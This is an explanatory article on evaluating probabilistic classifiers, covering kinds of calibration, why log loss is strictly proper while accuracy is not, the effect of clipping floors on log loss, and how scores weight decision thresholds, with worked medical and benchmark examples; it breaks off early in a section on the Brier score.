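# Log Loss, Accuracy and Probability Calibration: Evaluating Classifiers That Report Confidence

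## What does a classifier's stated confidence mean, and when is it calibrated?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or irises into one of three species. Many classifiers first compute a probability vector for each case, which is a list of non-negative numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. A rule then turns the vector into a label, nearly always by choosing the class with the largest number. If a flower's vector is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) over setosa, versicolor and virginica, the label is setosa, and 0.7 is what people usually call the classifier's confidence. With two classes, one number is enough because the other is 1 minus it, and choosing the larger is the same as using a cut-off of 0.5.

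The predicted label omits most of the information in the probability vector. Flowers with probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) are both labeled setosa. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the class with the highest probability is the true one, scores these predictions the same. Log loss scores them differently because it is computed from the probability given to the class that occurred.

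Family doctors in England need a probability, not just a label, when they decide which patients with worrying symptoms to send for urgent cancer tests. *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), ties this decision to risk. The group that drew up the recommendations weighed the expense and clinical drawbacks of testing more people and, with some exceptions, settled on a threshold of 3%. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance of cancer from a patient's symptoms and blood tests, and gives one patient 4% and another 0.1%. The most likely class for both is "no cancer", so a program that returned only labels would give them the same one. Under the 3% rule, only the first patient should go for tests. Other decisions have other thresholds, which a label with a 50% cut-off can't apply either. Under NICE's *Quality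 statement 3*, for example, doctors offer cholesterol-lowering medicine to adults whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more.

All of this assumes that a doctor can take the 4% at face value. If 5% of the patients given a 2% risk turned out to have cancer, doctors who followed the rule would send home people it was meant to catch.

A classifier is calibrated when its reported probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. In symbols, for two classes, P(Y = 1 | reported probability = s) = s for every value s that the classifier gives, where Y is 1 if the event happens. The idea came from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration*, a 2021 survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into bands ten points wide. It rained on 7 of the 31 occasions (23%)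 with a forecast of 20 to 29%, which is about right, and on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) with a forecast of 40 to 49%, which is somewhat more often than forecast. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because a single dry day after a forecast of 80% doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

Calibration makes average outcomes predictable. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that a person who sees only a calibrated classifier's reports can do no better, on average, than to treat them as true and pick the action with the best expected result. This is because outcomes occur in exactly the reported proportions among all cases that share a report, so the payoff calculated from the report equals the average payoff the person will get. If a calibrated classifier gives each of a thousand patients a 4% chance of cancer, the hospital can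 plan for about forty cancers.

### Calibration with three or more classes

With two classes there is one number to check. With more, different authors check different things under the same word, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, find the same notions in the literature under "a perplexing variety of names". Three versions matter most:

- Top-class calibration, which many papers call confidence calibration, concerns only the largest number in the vector. Among all cases whose largest probability is 0.6, the class that received it should be the true one 60% of the time: P(Y = top class | largest probability = s) = s.
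- Class-by-class calibration takes each class on its own. Among all cases in which class k received 0.3, whether or not k came out on top, k should occur in 30%: P(Y = k | p_k = s) = s, where p_k is the probability given to class k.
- Full multi-class calibration (also joint, canonical or strong calibration) concerns the whole vector. Of all flowers given (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), 70% should be setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica: P(Y = k | vector = q) = q_k for every class k.

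These conditions are equivalent for two classes but not for three. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference with a classifier for classes A, B and C that gives six different probability vectors, each equally often.

| Reported vector (A, B, C) | How often A, B and C occur | Top class, and how often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
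| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | C, 60% |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | B, 70% |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | C, 60% |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | B, 50% |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | A, 70% |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | A, 50% |

The largest probability is always 0.6, and the percentages in the last column average 60%, so the classifier has top-class calibration. It is also calibrated for each class separately. Class A is given a probability of 0.1 in the top two rows, where it occurs 20% and 0% of the time, an average of 10%, and the averages also match for every other class and value. But no row's full set of probabilities matches the actual frequencies. If A were the dangerous class, a user with the report (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) would face twice the stated risk, and a user with (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) would face none.

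Small probabilities like these can affect which action is best. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose classifier gives "no creature" a probability of 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" in one case and "animal" in another. A calibration check on only the top class treats these two outputs the same, although a driver might well act differently on them. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) likewise ties the need for full calibration to settings where an unlikely outcome would do severe harm.

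Top-class calibration can fail users in simpler ways too. Resin and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Its top probability of 0.4 is correct, but it chooses the wrong class, since the second is more common. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, object that top-class calibration pools people who were given different predictions. In their example, half the patients are told that they probably have disease 1 and half that they probably have disease 2, always with a probability of 0.6. The diagnosis is right for 20% of the disease 1 group and for everyone in the disease 2 group. Average accuracy is therefore 60%, which matches the reported probability, but 0.6 is far off for both groups. They found a milder form of this problem in a real network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10,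 a set of small photographs in ten classes. Among images with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545, but the network was right about 20% of the time when it chose one particular class and about 90% of the time when it chose another. Gupta and Ramdas propose checking the top probability separately for each predicted class, which would have exposed the problem in both the disease example and ResNet-50.

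A classifier that is calibrated class by class is usually also calibrated for its top class, but not always. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an exception with 40 cases. Class 1 receives a probability of 0.4 in twenty of them and occurs in eight, or 40%, as required. In ten of those twenty, class 2 has 0.6, and class 1 occurs five times. In the other ten, class 1 is the top class and occurs only three times. The extra occurrence when class 1 was the runner-up offsets the missing one when it was the top class. Among all cases with a top probability of 0.4, the predicted label is right in only 7 out of 20, or 35%.

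Full calibration implies the weaker versions, so it rules out all of these failures. But checking it requires many cases that received the same or nearly the same probability vector, which Gupta and Ramdas judge infeasible with even four or five classes. Published claims that a many-class model is "calibrated" therefore usually concern only the top class.

### Calibrated reports and true probabilities

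Even full calibration does not give the true probability for each case. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But the group may consist of some people who all have cancer and others of whom only 20% do. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, a patient could tell the two groups apart by which disease the report named. Here everyone gets the same report, so a patient cannot tell from it which group they are in.

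A calibrated classifier can report the wrong probability for every case even when its labels are as accurate as possible. Suppose a classifier reports only two values, 0.7 and 0.2. Among the cases at 0.7, half have a true probability of 0.85 and half 0.55; among those at 0.2, half have 0.35 and half 0.05. The true probabilities average 0.7 and 0.2 in the two groups, so the classifier is calibrated. Every report lies on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability, so no classifier could choose better labels. Yet every report is off by 15 percentage points. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a similar counterexample against the belief that a calibrated classifier outputs the true probabilities, which they describe as a common confusion in the literature.

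Evaluations don't routinely require a classifier's confidence to match the true probability for each case, because no one can observe that probability. A patient either has cancer or does not, so a single case shows only an outcome. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, call case-by-case agreement with the true probabilities "instance-wise" calibration and note that it is very hard to achieve in practice. We can, however, use data to check how often an outcome occurs within a group of cases.

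Many different classifiers can be calibrated on the same problem. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classifier is calibrated if it sorts cases into groups by any rule and predicts, for each case, the class frequencies of its group. A rule fine enough to keep every relevant difference between cases gives the true probabilities, while a rule that puts all cases in one group gives every case the same prediction.

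### Why calibration is not enough

Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a constant forecaster who, in every match, gives the home team a 60% chance of winning. If home teams do win 60% of matches, this forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who wants to know about a particular match. A second forecaster studies the teams and gives the home team a 90% chance in half the matches and a 30% chance in the other half. If home teams win at those rates, they still win 60% overall, and this forecaster is calibrated too. But if each forecaster predicts the more likely outcome, the second is right in 80% of matches and the first in 60%.

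The constant forecast satisfies even the stricter versions of calibration. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten photographs, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a model that answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 each time. If the model also assigns 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to toad each time, it satisfies even full calibration. Simeone points out that acting on calibrated reports is the best policy for someone who has only the reports, but that person must take the same action every time if the reports never vary.

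A classifier can also be nearly always right but report misleading confidence. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans. On 700 easy ones it reports 100% confidence and is right every time. On the other 300 it reports 99% confidence and is right on 270. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but it is right on only 90% of the scans where it reports 99% confidence. A hospital that trusted the 99% figure would expect 3 errors among those 300 scans and would get 30. Sending every scan below 95% confidence to a second reader would catch none of these errors, because the program never reports confidence that low.

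This program is overconfident because its probabilities are too extreme. An underconfident classifier's probabilities are too close to 50%, so events given 80% might happen 95% of the time and events given 20% might happen 5% of the time. With many classes, people mostly apply these terms to the top class, comparing its probability with the classifier's accuracy. A single model can be overconfident for some classes and underconfident for others. When ResNet-50 gave its top class a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, it was right 20% of the time for one predicted class and 90% for another.

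A more accurate classifier can be worse calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was 86.2% accurate, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9.4 percentage points. The older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate, with a gap of 3.8 points. The newer models were underconfident, whereas earlier studies had mostly found neural networks overconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a variant of the benchmark with different images, the gap grew by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older models and shrank by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues attribute both changes to unfamiliar images raising confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens overconfidence and partly cancels underconfidence. A classifier that is calibrated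 for one population of cases may therefore be poorly calibrated for another.

Developers fit the classifier on training data, learn any later correction of its probabilities on a separate calibration set, and check calibration on test data used in neither step. The sets must be separate because a classifier usually does better on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones. Predictions made with 99% confidence can be right 99% of the time on the training data but only 90% of the time on new data.

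## Why does log loss reward honest confidence when accuracy does not?

Take a test set of n cases and a classifier that gives each case a probability vector over K classes. For each case, look up the probability that the vector gave to the class that actually occurred, and call it t. The two measures use t differently:

Accuracy = (1/n) × (number of cases in which t is the largest probability in its vector)

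Log loss = −(1/n) × (sum of ln t over all n cases)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Log loss is 0 for a classifier that gave every true class a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit. With two classes, textbooks often write the log loss of one case as −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where p is the probability of class 1 and y is 1 if class 1 occurred and 0 if not. One of the two terms is always zero, so this equals the negative log of the probability given to the true class.

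| Probability given to the true class | Log loss for that case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 |
| 0 | infinite |

The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, includes an example in which a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.65 to the true classes of four emails. Every label is right, so accuracy is 100%, but the log loss is 0.216, mostly because of the last two emails. Reversing the logarithm makes this figure easier to interpret, since e^(−0.216) is 0.81, the geometric mean of the four probabilities.

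A useful baseline is a classifier that gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K. Its log loss is always ln K, which is 0.693 for two classes, 1.386 for four and 6.908 for a thousand. A classifier with a higher log loss would have scored better by giving every class the same probability, however accurate its labels are. Log loss also depends on how predictable the cases are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of cases.

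### Four reports for one case

Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An honest report gives these numbers. Its log loss is 0.357 if class 1 occurs, 1.609 if class 2 occurs and 2.303 if class 3 occurs, so its expected log loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.802. The same calculation gives the following expected log losses for three other reports.

| Report | Expected log loss | Excess over honest report | Expected accuracy |
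|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.802 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Timid (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.003 | 0.201 | 0.7 |
| Overconfident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.396 | 0.594 | 0.7 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 0.297 | 1/3, if ties share the credit |

The first three reports all rank class 1 highest, so they have the same accuracy. The overconfident report predicts the best available label but still has a worse log loss than the uniform guess. In the 70% of cases where class 1 occurs, its probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.020, which is 0.337 less than the honest report's 0.357. In the other 30%, its loss is 4.605, which is 2.996 more than the honest report's if class 2 occurs and 2.303 more if class 3 does.

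### Why the true probabilities give the lowest log loss

The example is one instance of a general theorem. Let p = (p_1, …, p_K) be the true probabilities and q = (q_1, …, q_K) the report. The expected log loss of q is −Σ p_k ln q_k, summed over the classes. Adding and subtracting Σ p_k ln p_k splits it in two:

−Σ p_k ln q_k = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The first sum on the right is the Shannon entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. It doesn't contain q, so no report can change it, and even someone who knows the true probabilities has this expected log loss. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) explains entropy with a guessing game in which one player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024 and the other finds it with ten yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining numbers. Each halving yields one bit of information, or 0.693 in natural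 logarithms, so the entropy of the unknown number is 10 bits, or 6.93. In the three-class example, the entropy is 0.802 in natural logarithms, a little more than one bit.

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, the extra loss that comes from reporting q when p is true. To prove that it is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q_k / p_k for each class that can occur gives

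Σ p_k ln(q_k / p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (q_k / p_k − 1) = Σ q_k − Σ p_k ≤ 0

The last step holds because the p_k sum to 1 and the q_k sum to at most 1. The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least 0. It equals 0 only if q_k = p_k for every class. Reporting any probabilities other than the true ones therefore raises the expected log loss.

For the same error in percentage points, overconfidence usually increases average log loss more than underconfidence does. If an event has a true probability of 0.8, reporting 0.9 adds 0.044 to the average loss, while reporting 0.7 adds 0.026. The honest report of 0.8 gives the lowest average loss.

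The argument applies to each case separately, so log loss also rewards a classifier for telling cases apart. Of the two calibrated forecasters of home wins, the one who always reports 60% has an expected log loss of 0.673, and the one who reports 90% or 30% has 0.468. If two classifiers tell cases apart equally well, the better calibrated one has the lower log loss. The scan-reading program that was right on only 90% of the scans to which it gave 99% confidence has a log loss of 0.141. Had it reported 90% for those scans, its log loss would have been 0.098, with no change in accuracy.

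Logistic regression and most neural network classifiers learn by minimising log loss on their training cases. Gneiting and Raftery note that fitting a model with a strictly proper score leads to the true parameters as the data grow, if the model has the right form. With limited data, the fitted model can still be overconfident on new cases, because the true probabilities minimise expected loss but not necessarily the loss on a particular training sample.

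### Accuracy is proper, but not strictly proper

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Log loss is strictly proper, as the proof shows. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A report's expected accuracy is the true probability of the class it ranks first. The honest report ranks the most likely class first, so no other report can beat it. But every report with the same top class has the same expected accuracy, from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (1, 0, 0) in the example, so accuracy does not penalize exaggerated confidence.

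Gneiting and Raftery trace this difference to the shape of a graph that plots the best possible expected score against the true probability of an event. Under mild technical conditions, a score is strictly proper exactly when this graph is curved everywhere. For log loss with two classes, the graph is the entropy, which forms an arch. For accuracy, it is the larger of p and 1 − p, which forms two straight lines that meet at 0.5. Reports on the same straight line earn the same expected accuracy, so reporting 0.51 scores as well as reporting 0.99 whenever the event is more likely than not.

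Some natural-looking scores are worse than accuracy in this respect. The "linear score" skips the logarithm and uses the probability given to the true class. In the three-class example, the honest report would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, while (1, 0, 0) would average 0.70. The linear score is improper because it rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about its counterpart for continuous quantities, which they reject "despite its intuitive appeal".

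A strictly proper rule rewards honesty on average, but a student who dislikes risk might still move a report of 0.9 towards the middle to avoid a very bad mark. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, calculated how far such a person should move it. The shift reached about 20 percentage points when the stakes were about as large as the person's risk tolerance, and stayed below 4 points when the stakes were a tenth of that. After scaling the three rules to give the same marks for perfect knowledge and for a uniform guess, Bickel found that the logarithmic rule had the smallest maximum shift.

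### Only the true class's probability counts

The log loss of a case depends on only one entry in the probability vector, the one for the class that occurred. Statisticians call a score with this property local. The other entries still affect the average loss over many cases. In the three-class example, the probability of class 2 sets the loss in the 20% of cases where class 2 occurs. Because the entries must sum to 1, raising one means lowering another.

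With three or more classes, log loss is the only strictly proper score that is local, apart from rescaling it or adding amounts that do not depend on the report. McCutcheon credits this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who proved it in 1966 for differentiable scores, and shows that it holds without differentiability. Gneiting and Raftery report that Bernardo, in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), proved the corresponding theorem for forecasts of continuous quantities.

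The argument for differentiable scores is short. Let f(t) be the loss when the true class received probability t. With three classes, the expected loss of the report (q_1, q_2, 1 − q_1 − q_2) is

p_1 f(q_1) + p_2 f(q_2) + p_3 f(1 − q_1 − q_2)

If the score is proper, its expected value has its minimum at q_1 = p_1 and q_2 = p_2, so the slope in both directions is zero there. That gives p_1 f′(p_1) = p_3 f′(p_3) and p_2 f′(p_2) = p_3 f′(p_3). Since these equations must hold for all possible true probabilities, x f′(x) has the same value for every x between 0 and 1. Calling that value −c gives f′(x) = −c/x, and setting f(1) = 0 gives f(x) = −c ln x.

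The argument fails with two classes because the condition becomes p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p), which relates each probability only to its complement. Many functions satisfy this condition, including (1 − t)². This function is half the two-class Brier score, which is the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the outcome coded as 0s and 1s.

#### What an evaluator gains

Under a local score such as log loss, the classifier that gave the true class more probability always scores better, which the Brier score does not guarantee. Suppose class 1 occurs after one classifier reported (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another reported (0.45, 0.275, 0.275). The first gave class 1 more probability and has the lower log loss, 0.693 against 0.799. The second has the lower Brier score, 0.454 against 0.5, because it spread the remaining probability more evenly.

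Such reversals occur in practice. Bickel rescored five years of midterm exams from a Stanford decision analysis course, in which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each question and received logarithmic scores. The rescoring used the quadratic rule, which ranks reports as the Brier score does, and the spherical rule, another strictly proper score. On one question, about 30% of the class would have been involved in a reversal, in which a student gave the right answer more probability than a classmate did but got no better a mark. The choice of score mattered much less for whole exams, where the rankings hardly changed and rank correlations were above 0.99.

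The classifier with the lowest log loss is also the one that gave the highest joint probability to all the observed labels, treating cases as independent, because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product. Statisticians call this joint probability the likelihood and use it to compare models. Bickel considers the agreement between log loss and likelihood perhaps the more important benefit of locality.

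McCutcheon adds an argument about evidence. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy assigns a probability of 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails followed by a six, and 0.2 to tails followed by another number. Beatrice assigns 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Amy gets a worse Brier score than Beatrice, although they gave heads the same probability. Log loss gives them the same score.

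#### What an evaluator gives up

Log loss is a local score, which means it ignores how a classifier divided the remaining probability among the other classes in a given case. Suppose a tumour is at stage 1 and two classifiers each gave stage 1 a probability of 0.5. If one gave the rest to stage 2 and the other gave it to stage 4, they have the same log loss, although the second was much further off. Bernardo defended this, holding that only the probability near the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery call the claim "subject to debate" and point out that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses. The objection has less force for unordered classes, such as species of iris, because there is no distance between them to measure.

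Among forecasting sites, Metaculus scores its forecasters with the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

### Zeros, infinite penalties and clipping

A single probability of 0 for a class that then occurs makes the log loss of the entire test set infinite. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had proved the rule's uniqueness but saw this as a practical obstacle to it, asking "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the rule makes a wrongly reported zero "an unforgivable sin". McCutcheon thinks this severity is fair. Someone who really gave an event zero probability would accept a bet against it at any odds, and would keep accepting such bets while losing them. A forecaster can avoid the infinite penalty by reporting even a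 one-in-a-trillion probability, which brings a penalty of only about 40 bits, or 27.6 in natural logarithms, if the event occurs.

Selten also complained that log loss is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, which forecasters rarely have a good basis for telling apart. McCutcheon replies that the choice matters little on average if the event really is rare. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, reporting 10⁻¹⁰ raises the expected log loss by only about 0.0001. Selten's objection is stronger when the event happens to occur in a finite test set. The forecaster who reported 10⁻¹⁰ then incurs a loss of 23.0 for that case instead of 11.5, which raises the average over 1,000 cases by 0.012. A single case can therefore decide which of two classifiers looks better when their average losses differ by about that much.

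Some classifiers often report probabilities of 0. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point called a leaf, then reports the share of each class among the training cases that reached the same leaf. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) cites the standard example of a leaf with five training cases, all from one class. The tree reports a probability of 1 for that class and 0 for the others. A common remedy, the Laplace correction, adds one imaginary case of each class. With four classes, the leaf then reports 6/9 for its own class and 1/9 for each of the others. The predicted label stays the same, but the log loss for a mistake falls from infinity to 2.2.

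Software usually handles zeros by clipping, which raises probabilities below a small floor to that floor and lowers those above 1 minus the floor to that value. The floor determines how large the penalty for a confident mistake can be. In scikit-learn it was 10⁻¹⁵ until version 1.2. Since then the default has been the machine precision of the numbers supplied, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for double precision and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for single precision. Users could once choose the floor, but the revised code on GitHub no longer allows this.

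### The Car Evaluation comparison

Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, compared a decision tree with a random forest, which averages the probabilities of many trees. In one of their datasets, Car Evaluation, the task is to sort 1,728 cars into four classes using six features. They split the data into five parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other four.

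| Model | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.9167 | 3.0035 |
| Random forest | 0.9039 | 0.3350 |
| Uniform guess | | 1.386 |

The tree is slightly more accurate than the forest, but its log loss is nine times as high and more than twice that of a uniform guess over four classes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tree was extremely overconfident when it made mistakes.

The log loss of 3.0035 can be reconstructed almost exactly from the tree's error rate. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class reports only probabilities of 0 and 1. Its correct predictions add nothing to the log loss. For each mistake, the software replaces the zero with a tiny floor value to keep the loss finite. At double precision the floor is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so each mistake adds −ln(2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), or 36.04. The tree was wrong in 8.33% of cases, and 0.0833 × 36.04 = 3.00.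 This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues do not state their software or their floor, but the older floor of 10⁻¹⁵ fits noticeably less well.

| Floor | Cost of a zero for the true class | Log loss of a 0-or-1 classifier with 8.33% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ (double precision) | 36.04 | 3.00 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.54 | 2.88 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.63 | 2.30 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ (single precision) | 15.94 | 1.33 |

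If the reconstruction is right, the tree's log loss depends only on its error rate and the floor. At single precision, the same predictions would have had a lower log loss than the uniform guess. The size of the gap between the tree and the forest therefore depends partly on the software used, though the forest has the lower log loss at every floor in the table.

Changing the tree's confidence but not its predicted labels would have removed most of the gap. Suppose the tree had reported 0.9167 for its chosen class every time and divided the remaining 0.0833 equally among the other three. Each correct prediction would have had a log loss of 0.087 and each mistake 3.58, for an average of 0.38, close to the forest's 0.335. This calculation uses an error rate known only after the test, but a developer could estimate it beforehand from a calibration set.

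### Ties in accuracy with large gaps in log loss

Obregon's study found a similar contrast in methods that condense a large collection of trees into a short list of if-then rules, each with its own class probabilities. Obregon's new method estimates those probabilities more carefully than its predecessor, partly by smoothing small counts. Across 23 datasets, it cut log loss by a median of 71.9% for rules extracted from random forests, but there was no statistically detectable difference in macro-F1, which, like accuracy, depends only on the labels.

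In *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models*, Yasuno, Kobayashi and Sakaguchi (2026) found a larger gap between models of a single type. Their model predicts a bridge component's condition at its next inspection from its current condition, its age, the bridge's length and area, and the traffic. These inputs have very different units, so engineers rescale them before fitting. They compared four ways of rescaling on ten kinds of component and chose the best by accuracy and fitting speed.

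One of the four, the Box-Cox transformation, raises each input to a power estimated from the training data. Fitting succeeded with it for only four of the ten components, but it was among the best for three of those.

| Component (test cases) | Accuracy, Box-Cox | Accuracy, other methods | Log loss, Box-Cox | Log loss, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing (1,995) | 0.483 | 0.459–0.460 | 14.26 | 1.98–2.05 |
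| Cross girder (275) | 0.396 | 0.393 | 16.64 | 2.97–3.44 |
| Slope protection (38) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 13.85 | about 1.28 |

For slope protection, all four methods were right on 18 of 38 cases, and Box-Cox won because it was the fastest. Its log loss was almost eleven times that of the others. That row is weak evidence alone, with 27 training and 38 test cases, but the bearing row shows a sevenfold gap on nearly 2,000 test cases. Yasuno and colleagues report a range of 7 to 13 times, although the log losses they list imply about 5 to 11.

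Clipping again explains the size of these figures. The study used a floor of 10⁻¹², so a prediction that gives the true outcome zero probability has a log loss of 27.63. Multiplying this by the Box-Cox error rates gives 14.28 for bearings, 16.68 for cross girders and 14.54 for slope protection, all close to the reported values. The Box-Cox models were wrong more than half the time, and they must have given the true outcome almost no probability in nearly all of those cases. Yasuno and colleagues suspect that a Box-Cox power estimated from a few dozen or a few hundred bridges distorts inputs outside the range of the training data. They now recommend checking that log loss has not become materially worse before accepting a faster method.

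## Which decisions does each measure stand for, and when is log loss the wrong choice?

When accuracy and log loss rank two classifiers differently, as they did for the decision tree and the random forest, the better classifier is the one whose probabilities lead to better decisions. Each measure rests on an assumption about what those decisions are, which a short calculation shows for two classes.

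### From costs to a threshold

Someone has to decide whether to act on a possible event, such as treating a patient who may have a disease. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use a cost model that goes back to a 1922 paper by Angstrom on weather warnings. Acting costs C whether or not the event occurs, and failing to act when it occurs costs a larger amount, L. Only the ratio c = C/L matters, so L can be set to 1. The model counts only avoidable costs, so treating a sick patient counts as 0 because not treating would have cost more. A false alarm costs c, and a miss costs 1 − c because acting would still have cost c. The average avoidable cost per case is called the regret.

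If the event has probability p, the expected cost is (1 − p)c for acting and p(1 − c) for not acting. Acting has the lower expected cost when c − pc < p − pc, which simplifies to p > c, so the best threshold is the cost ratio c. NICE's 3% rule for suspected cancer corresponds to c = 0.03, which makes a missed cancer 0.97/0.03, or about 32, times as bad as a needless referral.

A user can apply this rule to a reported probability s only if the classifier is calibrated. If it is badly calibrated, the best cut-off for s may be different, and finding it amounts to recalibrating the classifier. Flores and colleagues credit this result to *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012).

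### Accuracy covers a single threshold

At c = 1/2, false alarms and misses both cost 1/2, so the regret is half the error rate:

Accuracy = 1 − 2 × (regret at c = 1/2)

Accuracy suits a user who considers both errors equally bad. Flores and colleagues give prostate cancer screening as a case where this assumption is absurd. A missed cancer can lead to death, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Setting c to 1/2 treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

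Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two tests for cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, in a group where 20% have it. A missed case leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is fairly harmless. The specific test finds 50% of the cases and clears 95% of the healthy patients, while the sensitive test finds 95% and clears 50%. The specific test is more accurate, at 86% against 59%. But at a threshold of 5%, where a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless operation, the sensitive test has the lower regret, at 0.030 against 0.097.

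### Log loss adds up all thresholds

Take one report s, and suppose that the event occurs. Users whose threshold is at or below s act and lose nothing. Users with a higher threshold c do not act, and lose 1 − c. Now give each threshold the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) and add up the losses:

∫ from s to 1 of (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from s to 1 of 1/c dc = −ln s

If the event does not occur, the users with thresholds below s raise a false alarm and lose c each:

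∫ from 0 to s of c/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from 0 to s of 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − s)

These are the two possible log losses of a report. Averaging over all cases gives

Log loss = ∫ from 0 to 1 of R(c)/(c(1 − c)) dc

where R(c) is the regret of users with threshold c. Shuford, Albert and Massengill first wrote proper scores as integrals of this kind in 1966, and Schervish showed in 1989 that they sum over decision problems with different costs.

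Log loss gives a threshold of 50% a weight of 4, a threshold of 10% a weight of 11, and a threshold of 1% a weight of 101. This weighting is even on the log-odds scale, ln(c/(1 − c)), where the distance from 1% to 10% is slightly longer than the distance from 10% to 50%. If a classifier reports 1% and the event occurs, the log loss is 4.605, half of which comes from users with thresholds between 1% and 10% and half from users with higher thresholds. Log loss therefore suits a classifier whose users include many people with extreme costs, such as those who guard against rare disasters.

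### The Brier score weights thresholds evenly

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the average squared distance between the reported probabilities and the outcome. With two classes, the two squared errors are always equal, and medical researchers usually count only one of them, (y − s)², where y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Obregon counts both, which doubles the score. Published Brier scores are comparable only if they use the same convention.

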